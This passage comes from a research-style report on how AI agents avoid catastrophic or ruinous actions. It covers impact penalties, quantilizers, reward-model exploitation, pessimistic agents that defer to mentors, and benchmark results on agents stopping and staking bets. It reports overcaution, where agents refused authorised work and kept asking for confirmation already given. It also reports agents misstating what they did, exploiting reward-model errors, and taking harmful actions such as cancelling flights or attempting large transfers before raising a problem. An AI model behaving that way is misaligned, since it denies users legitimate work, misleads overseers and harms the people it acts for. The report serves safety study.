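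Poor overseers slow this down. Suppose a harmful action beats the baseline by 5 points of utility, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 10 points in total. A λ of 0.5 is enough to rule out the harmful action. If the scores differ by only 1 point, λ has to reach 5, which takes at least 53 losses when it starts from zero. If the scores are identical, no λ is high enough to rule the action out.

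Overman and Bayati tested the method in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose from about five actions at each step, with five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. A violation counted as a loss only if the agent could have avoided it. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

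| Target | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15% target, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. With the 5% target, the violation rate was slightly above target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. In those runs, λ peaked at 0.82 on average. If the agent always took the baseline action at roughly that level, the theorem guaranteed a rate of at most about 14% after 100 steps, well above the observed rate. The violation counts came from Sonnet 4.5 itself, so they would omit any violation it failed to recognise.

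### An average loss assumes survival

The guarantee limits the average loss, so it is useful only if the agent survives each loss. An agent that loses its whole reserve once in 1,000 actions meets a target of 0.1% average loss, even though that one loss ruins it.

The update also handles rare disasters badly. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, 1,000 clean actions lower λ by 5, which could permit an action the agent previously refused. The agent therefore becomes less cautious the longer it goes without a disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

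Late discovery makes the problem worse. If a loss can take 100 actions to be discovered, the agent may repeat the mistake 100 times before λ adjusts. The method therefore works best for small, frequent losses that are discovered quickly, such as fees for returning wrong orders. A developer could also set a minimum for λ, so that a long record without losses cannot reduce the penalty to zero.

### Quantilizers

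Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that does not need to measure side effects. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, with common actions in that share more likely to be picked than rare ones.

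Restricting the choice to the top share makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a and c(a) is its harm, which is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = ordinary expected harm / q

Suppose people doing a job would choose, one time in 10,000, a plan that ruins the company. Their expected harm is then 0.0001 of the reserve. For an agent that picks from the best 1% of plans, the expected harm is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 of the reserve.

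The bound holds even if the agent's estimates are badly wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common plans, and an error gives the one ruinous plan the highest score. An agent that takes the best-looking plan is certain to choose it, but the quantilizer chooses it only one time in 100. The optimizer's curse gets worse as an agent compares more options, while this bound depends only on q and the ordinary level of harm.

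A developer can get the same bound by asking a language model for 100 plans and taking the best one. If the model produces a ruinous plan one time in 10,000, there is at most a 1% chance that one appears among the 100. Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility for a given bound, but its advantage over taking the best of 100 can be small. If the plans' scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Here the base distribution is the model's own behaviour, so the developer has to know how often the model produces ruinous plans.

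### How far to narrow the choice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formula that helps choose q. If the score omits some harm but no benefit, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the ordinary level of the omitted harm. Suppose ordinary plans have an average score of zero with a standard deviation of 2% of the reserve, and k is 0.01% of the reserve.

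| Plans the agent picks from | Average score | Most omitted harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.01% | −0.01% |
| Best 10% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Best 1% | 5.3% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Best 0.1% | 6.7% | 10% | −3.3% |

Optimising too hard has the same effect here as overbetting. Narrowing the choice from the best 1% of actions to the best 0.1% adds 1.4 points to the average score but 9 points to the possible harm. Carey points out in the forum post *when to use quantilization* that as the fraction q approaches zero, the possible harm, k/q, grows without limit, and the average score almost never grows fast enough to make up for it.

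The post also considers agents that maximise a mixture of usefulness and similarity to ordinary behaviour. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action, which may cause unlimited hidden harm. An agent with an impact penalty faces the same danger if the penalty doesn't capture the harm.

The guarantee fails if ordinary behaviour is safe only because hidden benefits make up for hidden harms. Choosing the top 1% by score could then keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

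The developer also needs a reliable estimate of ordinary harm, and a short clean record is too little data to provide one. If the ordinary rate of ruin could be as high as 1%, the bound at q = 1% is 100%, so it gives no protection.

MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound covers only one decision, so the risk of ruin builds up over many. Applying the rule to each step of a plan is worse, because an agent that picks from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. The agent should instead apply the rule to whole plans.

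Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, so a maximising agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with imitating human players, they did substantially better only in the hopping game, with q at 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from limited samples of human play and copied it imperfectly, which may explain the weaker results.

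GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A supporter of training AI systems to be risk-averse, replying in the comments on Forethought's newsletter, likewise treats how to train one as an open question.

### Heavy-tailed errors and milder limits

Developers of language models often use a milder limit on optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to give answers that score well on a reward model, which predicts human ratings. They subtract a penalty from the score to discourage the model from exploiting the reward model's errors. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the base model, its version before this training. KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers.

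Because KL divergence is an average, a rare answer can become far more likely while adding little to the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely, and its divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, about 4.6. A model that raises the chance of one answer from one in a million to one in 100 makes it 10,000 times as likely, but its divergence is only 0.08.

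This matters when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a model can then reach any average reward, however high, with almost no divergence from the base and no improvement in true quality. It does this by slightly increasing how often it gives answers whose rewards are hugely overestimated. For example, it can raise the average reward by about one point if it has a 1/t probability of giving an answer with an error above t. The table shows the divergence this causes for two kinds of error.

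| Size of error, t | Heavy tail: chance of a larger error is 1/t³ | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

Exploiting a larger error incurs a larger penalty when errors are normally distributed, which discourages it, but the penalty is smaller when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. They think the errors are probably related to quality in practice, so even light tails may not guarantee this improvement.

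Heavy-tailed errors also affect quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random from all actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen actions back down to the average for all actions, because almost all the highest scores are errors. A quantilizer with a very small q would then gain no true value, and its limit on harm would be weaker than with a larger q.

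Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models greatly overrated. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They could not search all possible text. An agent's estimates of money may also behave differently, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

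Capping the reward prevents extreme errors from dominating, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to consider huge losses. An agent protecting a reserve could instead cap only its estimated gains, so that a wildly overestimated profit would have a limited effect on its decision while a possible loss of the whole reserve would still count in full.

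## Assuming the worst and asking for help

An impact penalty fails when the agent wrongly predicts what an action will do. The agent can guard against this by considering several predictions that fit the evidence and acting on the worst of them. It can also hand the decision to a person. The two methods are best combined, because an agent that always assumes the worst and never asks for help may refuse most of the work its principal wants done.

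### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that assumes the worst and asks for help. It considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what would follow from any series of actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total exceeds a set share β, such as 95%.
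2. For each plan it could follow, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It chooses the plan for which this worst case is highest.
4. It then decides whether to defer to a mentor, who can be a person or a program that people already trust. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

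Suppose an agent has found an old storage volume, which it can delete or leave alone. The probabilities and rewards here are invented.

| World-model | Probability | Reward for deleting | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staging uses the volume | 80% | 1 | 0.6 |
| The live database uses it too | 16% | 0 | 0.6 |
| It is about to fill up and crash the whole system | 4% | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward deletes the volume, because deleting is worth 0.84 on average and leaving it 0.58. With β at 75%, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first model and would also delete. At 95% it keeps the first two. The worst case is now 0 for deleting and 0.6 for leaving, so the agent would choose to leave the volume alone. At 97% it keeps all three models, both options have a worst case of 0, and the mentor decides.

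Once the agent keeps a model, the model's exact probability no longer affects the agent's own choice of plan. An agent that gave the second model a probability of 30% instead of 16% would still leave the volume alone at β = 95%. The agent is therefore less sensitive to estimation error, much as the robust Kelly bettor was when betting on the lowest plausible odds.

### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

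(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a hypothetical copy of that model with a trap in it. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Its initial probability is c times w.

Until E happens, the copy and the true model fit the evidence equally well, so the copy remains c times as probable as the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy among its models, and any plan that would cause E next has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. This works even if nobody has listed E in advance or knows how to describe it.

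The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is 10%, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% takes a β of 99.999%. If the agent first watches the mentor until it gives the true model a probability of 90%, a β of 99.91% is enough.

The theorem also covers harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent may be as reluctant to try a new backup tool as to delete its first database. Once the mentor has deleted a live database, that event has a precedent and the guarantee no longer applies to it. The agent is also an idealisation. The true world-model has to be among those it considers, the calculation is intractable in general, and there is no bound on how long the long-run results take to hold.

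### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a Bayesian calculation over world-models. Their agent tries to maximise

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ_t is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The product is its chance of getting through all T steps. Kelly's gambler also maximises a product, of the factors by which each bet multiplies the reserve, and in both cases a single zero wipes out everything before it. But a growth factor can be greater than 1, so a gambler can win back a loss. No μ can exceed 1, so nothing the agent does later makes up for a risk it has already taken.

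Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that average regret per step fall to zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million is on track to meet that standard, although any one of those mistakes could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues require both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero as the number of steps grows.

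The agent learns only by asking a mentor, because it cannot observe how close an action came to disaster. It can reuse the mentor's action in similar situations, since Plaut and colleagues assume that doing so adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the situations.

Even so, the goal is impossible in general. For any agent that asks for help less and less often, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half its guesses are wrong. A wrong action causes a catastrophe only about one time in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000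 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

### When an agent can learn to stop asking

The goal becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. The class of rules "approve every invoice below a certain amount" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the larger of two invoices and rejects the smaller. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. They prove the same result without the condition on concentration if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

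Their algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. At random moments, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the rules that recommend a different action. At other times, it picks a rule according to the weights. If the mentor has already chosen the action that rule recommends in a similar situation, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the check for familiarity limits how dangerous each one can be.

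*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn rewards, and whose actions change the situations it meets later. In one example, an agent chooses between two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Some earlier theories compare an agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent already in Hell would get a perfect score. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place.

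By this stricter standard, the average shortfall in reward and the rate of asking for help still fall to zero, although the total shortfall can keep growing. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so the proof multiplies a bound on the added risk of catastrophe by the number of steps plus one. Because that risk shrinks as the number of steps grows, the shortfall per step shrinks too.

The agent's requests for help can be extremely slow to taper off. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, reaching a tenth would take 10,000 steps with n = 1 and 10²² steps with n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that starting from existing data could speed it up.

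It also relies on a perfect test of whether a situation is familiar, which nobody has. A test that compared only the wording of commands might have treated the PocketOS deletion as routine, even though the important difference was what the access token could reach.

### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

The same caution can be used to filter actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If only that member foresees harm, a majority vote will miss it, but the committee's highest estimate of harm will be at least as high as that member's.

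Since real theories are not equally plausible, the filter ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The filter blocks an action if any kept theory puts the chance of harm above a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the filter never underestimates the true chance of harm.

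Suppose an agent gives a 2% probability to the theory that the live database uses a volume, and deleting the volume would otherwise be harmless. The average chance of harm is 2%, so an averaging filter with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. A filter that kept this theory would put the chance of harm at 100% and block the deletion. But the guarantee requires the filter to keep very unlikely theories. If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 can be enough to block an action.

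Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulated game in which the player had ten options and learned how much reward each one gave. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The filter rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler filter based on the average chance of harm, so the extra caution brought no clear benefit in this game.

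Even a filter that used the true chances of harm allowed many explosions with a 10% threshold, because the risk built up over as many as 25 rounds.

### When a cautious rule refuses everything

For almost any action, someone can construct a theory that fits all the evidence so far and predicts disaster next time. The copies in Cohen and Hutter's proof are theories of this kind. An agent that takes every such theory seriously will never act. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

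An operator whose filter blocks routine work can easily raise α or C until the work gets through, but may lose the guarantee by doing so. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that commercial incentives push agents toward acting. Companies often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how few turns they take, and an agent that stops to ask does worse on both measures. This argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of what operators do.

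One reply is that a worst-case rule paralyses an agent only when the agent has no safe default. If leaving the volume alone is acceptable under every plausible theory, an agent that refuses to delete it loses only the benefit of deletion. An agent can also add a safer option. Suppose it first makes and tests a backup, so that deleting the volume is worth 0.9 if only staging uses it, 0.7 if the live database does, and 0.9 if it was about to fill up. The worst case is then 0.7, and the agent deletes the volume even with β at 97%.

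If no option is safe under every theory, the agent needs a mentor, as Bengio and colleagues also suggest. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the agent to a narrow job, such as issuing refunds, then list the main things that could go wrong and ignore far-fetched theories. This does not protect against anything missing from the list, so the agent's access has to be equally narrow. The objection is therefore strongest against general-purpose agents with broad access, and much weaker against an agent that does one job and can always pass a case to a person.

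### How often current agents stop when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same except for one change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

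| Model | Carried out the task when it should | Stopped when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On average, the agents failed to stop properly in about 41% of the cases where they should have. This 41% is made up of about 20% in which they neither held back nor objected, 18% in which they took no harmful action but never said that they were stopping, and 3% in which they acted and then claimed to have held back. Wrongful stopping is harder to measure. The agents failed 19% of the tasks they should have carried out, but some of those failures were unsuccessful attempts, so they wrongly stopped less often than that.

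The agents hardly took account of what was at stake. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the cases where the task would have changed something, and in 61.8% of those where it only called for a report. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

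The newest models in the test date from spring 2026. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but were worse at stopping, so more capable agents aren't always more careful.

A general instruction to be careful can make an agent almost useless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on scenarios involving staff records and computer infrastructure. The agent lacked information or permission in the 120 hazardous scenarios and had the user's explicit authorisation in the 24 safe ones. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of hazardous actions the agent blocked, and the second is the share of authorised tasks it completed.

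| Model | No safety instruction | Instruction to be careful | Separate check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, a fall from 79% to 4%. Each task counts for about four percentage points, but the fall is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o and the Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The separate check is ordinary software that pauses the agent when a required detail is missing or when it cannot confirm the current state of the system. It also uses another model to judge from the conversation whether the user has approved the action.

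### What a question costs

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compared asking the user with the alternatives at the same moment in a task. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they copied the situation and had an agent continue with each available option. These were asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. They scored each continuation for success, with deductions for the interaction involved and for any irreversible action that lacked the necessary permission.

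Always committing scored 0.210 below the best single choice, always asking scored 0.165 below it, and always looking something up scored only 0.007 below it. An unsure agent should therefore usually check what it can find out for itself before asking for help.

The researchers then trained a small model to choose among the four options on behalf of agents built on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It raised the agents' average scores on unfamiliar kinds of tasks by 0.02 to 0.06, but they also took irreversible actions without permission more often. The small model hardly ever chose to ask. In 24 pairs of cases, the researchers moved a missing fact from the agent's environment to the user's knowledge, so that the agent could no longer look it up. The small model still favored looking it up every time. These agents are much weaker than the leading ones, but the result suggests that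 training an agent to finish more tasks does not by itself teach it when to ask.

### When to ask a person

A developer can work out which actions are worth a question. Let q be the chance that the action would fail, s the share of bad actions that the person would catch, and w the share of good actions that the person would wrongly stop. For small stakes, the agent should ask if

q × s × loss > (1 − q) × w × gain + cost of asking

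Suppose a change to a live database would gain $500 if it worked and lose $30,000 if it failed, with a 2% chance of failure. The person reviewing it catches 80% of bad changes, wrongly stops 5% of good ones, and spends $20 worth of time. Asking prevents an average loss of $480 and costs about $45 in time and wrongly stopped changes, so the agent should ask. If restarting a test server would gain $5 or lose $50, with a 3% chance of failure, asking would save an average of $1.20 and cost more than $20. The formula undervalues asking when the loss would take much of the reserve, because it counts every dollar equally.

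An approval reduces the risk only to the extent that the person can recognise a bad action. If the firm's reserve is $50,000, the database change risks 60% of it to gain 1%, which passes the logarithmic test only if the chance of failure is below about 1.1%. If the person who catches 80% of bad changes approves it, the chance of failure falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the agent can go ahead. If the person catches only a third of them, it falls to 1.4%, and the agent should still decline.

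Asking too many questions can make the answers worse. Suppose a person can examine 20 requests a day and catches 80% of the bad ones. If the agent sends 200, and the person examines 20 at random and approves the rest unread, they will catch only 8% of the bad ones. The agent should therefore reserve its questions for the actions where asking is expected to reduce losses the most. People may also lose the skill of checking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills and attention people need to catch its errors.

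They recommend that an agent seeking approval name the exact action and its key details instead of asking "are you sure?" Even that may not be enough, because Crane, the founder of PocketOS, might well have approved a request to delete a staging volume. The agent should therefore also list everything the command could destroy.

Approving an action is also harder than choosing one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions unaided. In their design, and in both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of judging the agent's proposal. This is safer but takes more of the mentor's time, so it suits rare decisions with large stakes.

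All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so they offer little protection if the mentor is likely to make a fatal mistake eventually. Plaut and colleagues conclude that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent.

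## Whether AI agents follow a sizing rule

A sizing rule protects a reserve only if the agent follows it. Language models can explain the Kelly criterion and write correct code for it, but they often stake a different amount when they have money to bet. An agent can also follow the rule exactly and still lose its reserve because its forecasts are wrong. These problems need different fixes, so useful experiments record both what the agent believed and what it staked.

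### A season of Premier League bets

KellyBench, a test from April 2026, has an agent bet on football matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agent starts with £220. It has past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and it can write and run its own prediction software. On each matchday it can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. Its reward after each matchday is the logarithm of the ratio of its new bankroll to its old one. The Kelly stake maximises the average value of this reward.

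Five models each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | How the runs sized their bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 4% to 8% of the bankroll, with one run switching to penny bets |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 15% to 25% of Kelly |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 5% of the bankroll, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
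| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | Flat stakes, or 5% to 10% of Kelly |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | Mostly improvised |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six ended in bankruptcy.

### Forecasts worse than the odds

The agents lost money mainly because their predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. KellyBench measures this with log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), where lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the odds. The gap was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi.

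Log loss is directly related to growth. Suppose a gambler divides the whole bankroll among all the possible results of a match, in proportion to their own probabilities. Then

growth = market's log loss − gambler's log loss − ln(1 + margin)

The margin is the amount by which the probabilities implied by the odds add up to more than 100%, and it averaged about 5.3%. A gambler who predicted as well as the market would lose about 5% of the bankroll per match, and one with GPT-5.4's gap would lose about 6.5%. No agent bet this way, but the formula shows the disadvantage they faced. The right stake is zero unless an agent knows something about a match that the odds do not reflect.

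In one Claude run, the agent sized its bets properly and still lost. It had chosen to stake a quarter of the Kelly amount. On the opening day, newly promoted Burnley played Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but the agent's software estimated 40.1%.

| Bet | Agent's probability | Payout per £1, including the stake | Quarter Kelly stake | Stake placed |
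|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 40.1% | £8.00 | £17.35 | £17 |
| Draw | 26.9% | £5.50 | £5.86 | £6 |
| Fewer than 2.5 goals | 49.5% | £2.20 | £4.08 | £5 |

The agent followed its rule almost to the pound. Manchester City won 3–0, and the agent lost all three bets and was down 12.7% after one match. The Kelly stake on each bet would have been zero at the market's probabilities.

Promoted teams caused problems throughout, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general way of handling them. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the data contained none of its Premier League matches. One Kimi run calculated a 233% edge on Sheffield United, another promoted club, from the club's average results over several decades.

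Ordinary prediction software has the same problem. *Accuracy Without Profit* tested three standard machine-learning methods on Premier League odds from 2000 to 2021. The methods' probabilities were overconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.11, and Kelly staking on them raised the risk of bankruptcy instead of increasing wealth. One GLM-5 run in KellyBench went bankrupt even though it used quarter Kelly stakes.

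### Kelly code that never ran

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent sized its bets without using Kelly or any other principled method. In seven runs, which may overlap with those nine, the agent wrote Kelly code but never called it.

In one run, Kimi wrote a correct quarter Kelly function, but repeated formatting errors in its commands kept it from using the function. It was about 16% ahead when a garbled command placed a losing bet of £251, or 98% of its money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. Under quarter Kelly, no forecast could have justified that stake, because the limit is 25% even for a bet that is certain to win. In another run, Kimi calculated a Kelly stake for its last bet but bet everything instead.

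Other runs used a formula but gave it the wrong inputs or conditions. One Gemini run calculated every stake from a bankroll of £200, whatever its bankroll was. It made 33.7%, and the mistake only slowed its growth, but the same code would have staked too much after heavy losses. A second Gemini run loosened its conditions to accept bets on which it expected to lose up to 10% on average, for which the Kelly stake is zero. A third put 38% of its bankroll on 13 bets on a single matchday.

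Agents also diagnosed faults without fixing them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly attributed its losses to an assumed 25% draw rate and an overestimate of home advantage, but it never changed either assumption.

### What the better runs did

The Claude run that lost on Burnley found that its software relied too heavily on how often home teams usually win. It rebuilt the software to shrink its forecasts toward the bookmakers' odds, as a Bayesian would recommend. Its bankroll fell to £135, then recovered to £219, almost exactly where it started. Another Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of Kelly after a series of losses.

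A GPT-5.4 run on KellyBench compared its forecasts with the odds and found that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971. It concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday, so this was the closest the agent could get to staking nothing.

A cap on bet size helped Claude's most profitable run. Its test on past matches had shown a return of 9,858% because the software had accidentally trained on the results it was predicting. An agent that believed this figure could have staked almost everything, but Claude used quarter Kelly and never put more than 8% of its bankroll on any single bet.

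GPT-5.4 had the best average return and did not use the Kelly formula in any run. Staking a fixed percentage of the current bankroll ignores differences in edge, but it also prevents the agent from betting most where it is most mistaken. Luck mattered too. GPT-5.4's best run staked 8% a bet, lost ten bets in a row, and then collected £86.40, including the stake, from one bet at ten to one. Without that payout, and ignoring its effect on later stakes, the run would have finished about 5% down.

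### How much the results can prove

Finding an edge in Premier League betting is unusually hard. An agent that knows as much as the market loses about five pence per pound staked, so the losses are weak evidence of how agents would do in less competitive work. They are better evidence of how agents size bets when they have no edge. The agents had to bet every matchday, but penny bets satisfied that requirement, so it does not excuse the large losses.

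A human analyst with two years' experience of football models and a week to prepare made a 5.1% profit, although the analyst's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that the strategy would lose money. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%.

All 25 runs covered the same season, so one surprising result could affect many of them. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude was small enough to be due to chance. The models may also have seen the season's results during training, which should have helped them, but they still lost.

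Newer models have replaced all five, so the returns reflect agents from early 2026. Explicit guidance might have helped those agents. Three Claude runs given the criteria experts used to grade strategies, which included fractional Kelly staking, lost only 0.7% on average. The criteria also covered forecasting, so better sizing may account for only part of the improvement. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers, some on Kelly betting, did not help.

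### The same forecasts under five staking rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed decisions that an AI agent had made on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. They used ordinary software to apply five staking rules to the same forecasts and prices, which makes it easier to see what the staking rule contributes.

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
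|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Stakes proportional to the estimated edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on edges above five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass a set of checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the checks | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. Staking more on larger estimated edges turned a moderate loss into a disastrous one, because some of the largest edges were the agent's worst mistakes. Staking by estimated edge helped once checks had rejected trades with old data, low confidence, too little trading activity or too much money already on the same event.

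Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should filter its forecasts before sizing its bets. The first four rules support this, but the profit in the last row is less certain, because a few large winners among the 42 trades could explain it and because the replay valued unresolved bets at their market price on a chosen date.

Leaving the whole decision to the model has worked badly in live trading. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 of real money for 57 days on Kalshi, another prediction market. Wang and colleagues report that all six lost between 16% and 31% and often ignored the risk advice in their instructions.

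### Choosing a new stake after every loss

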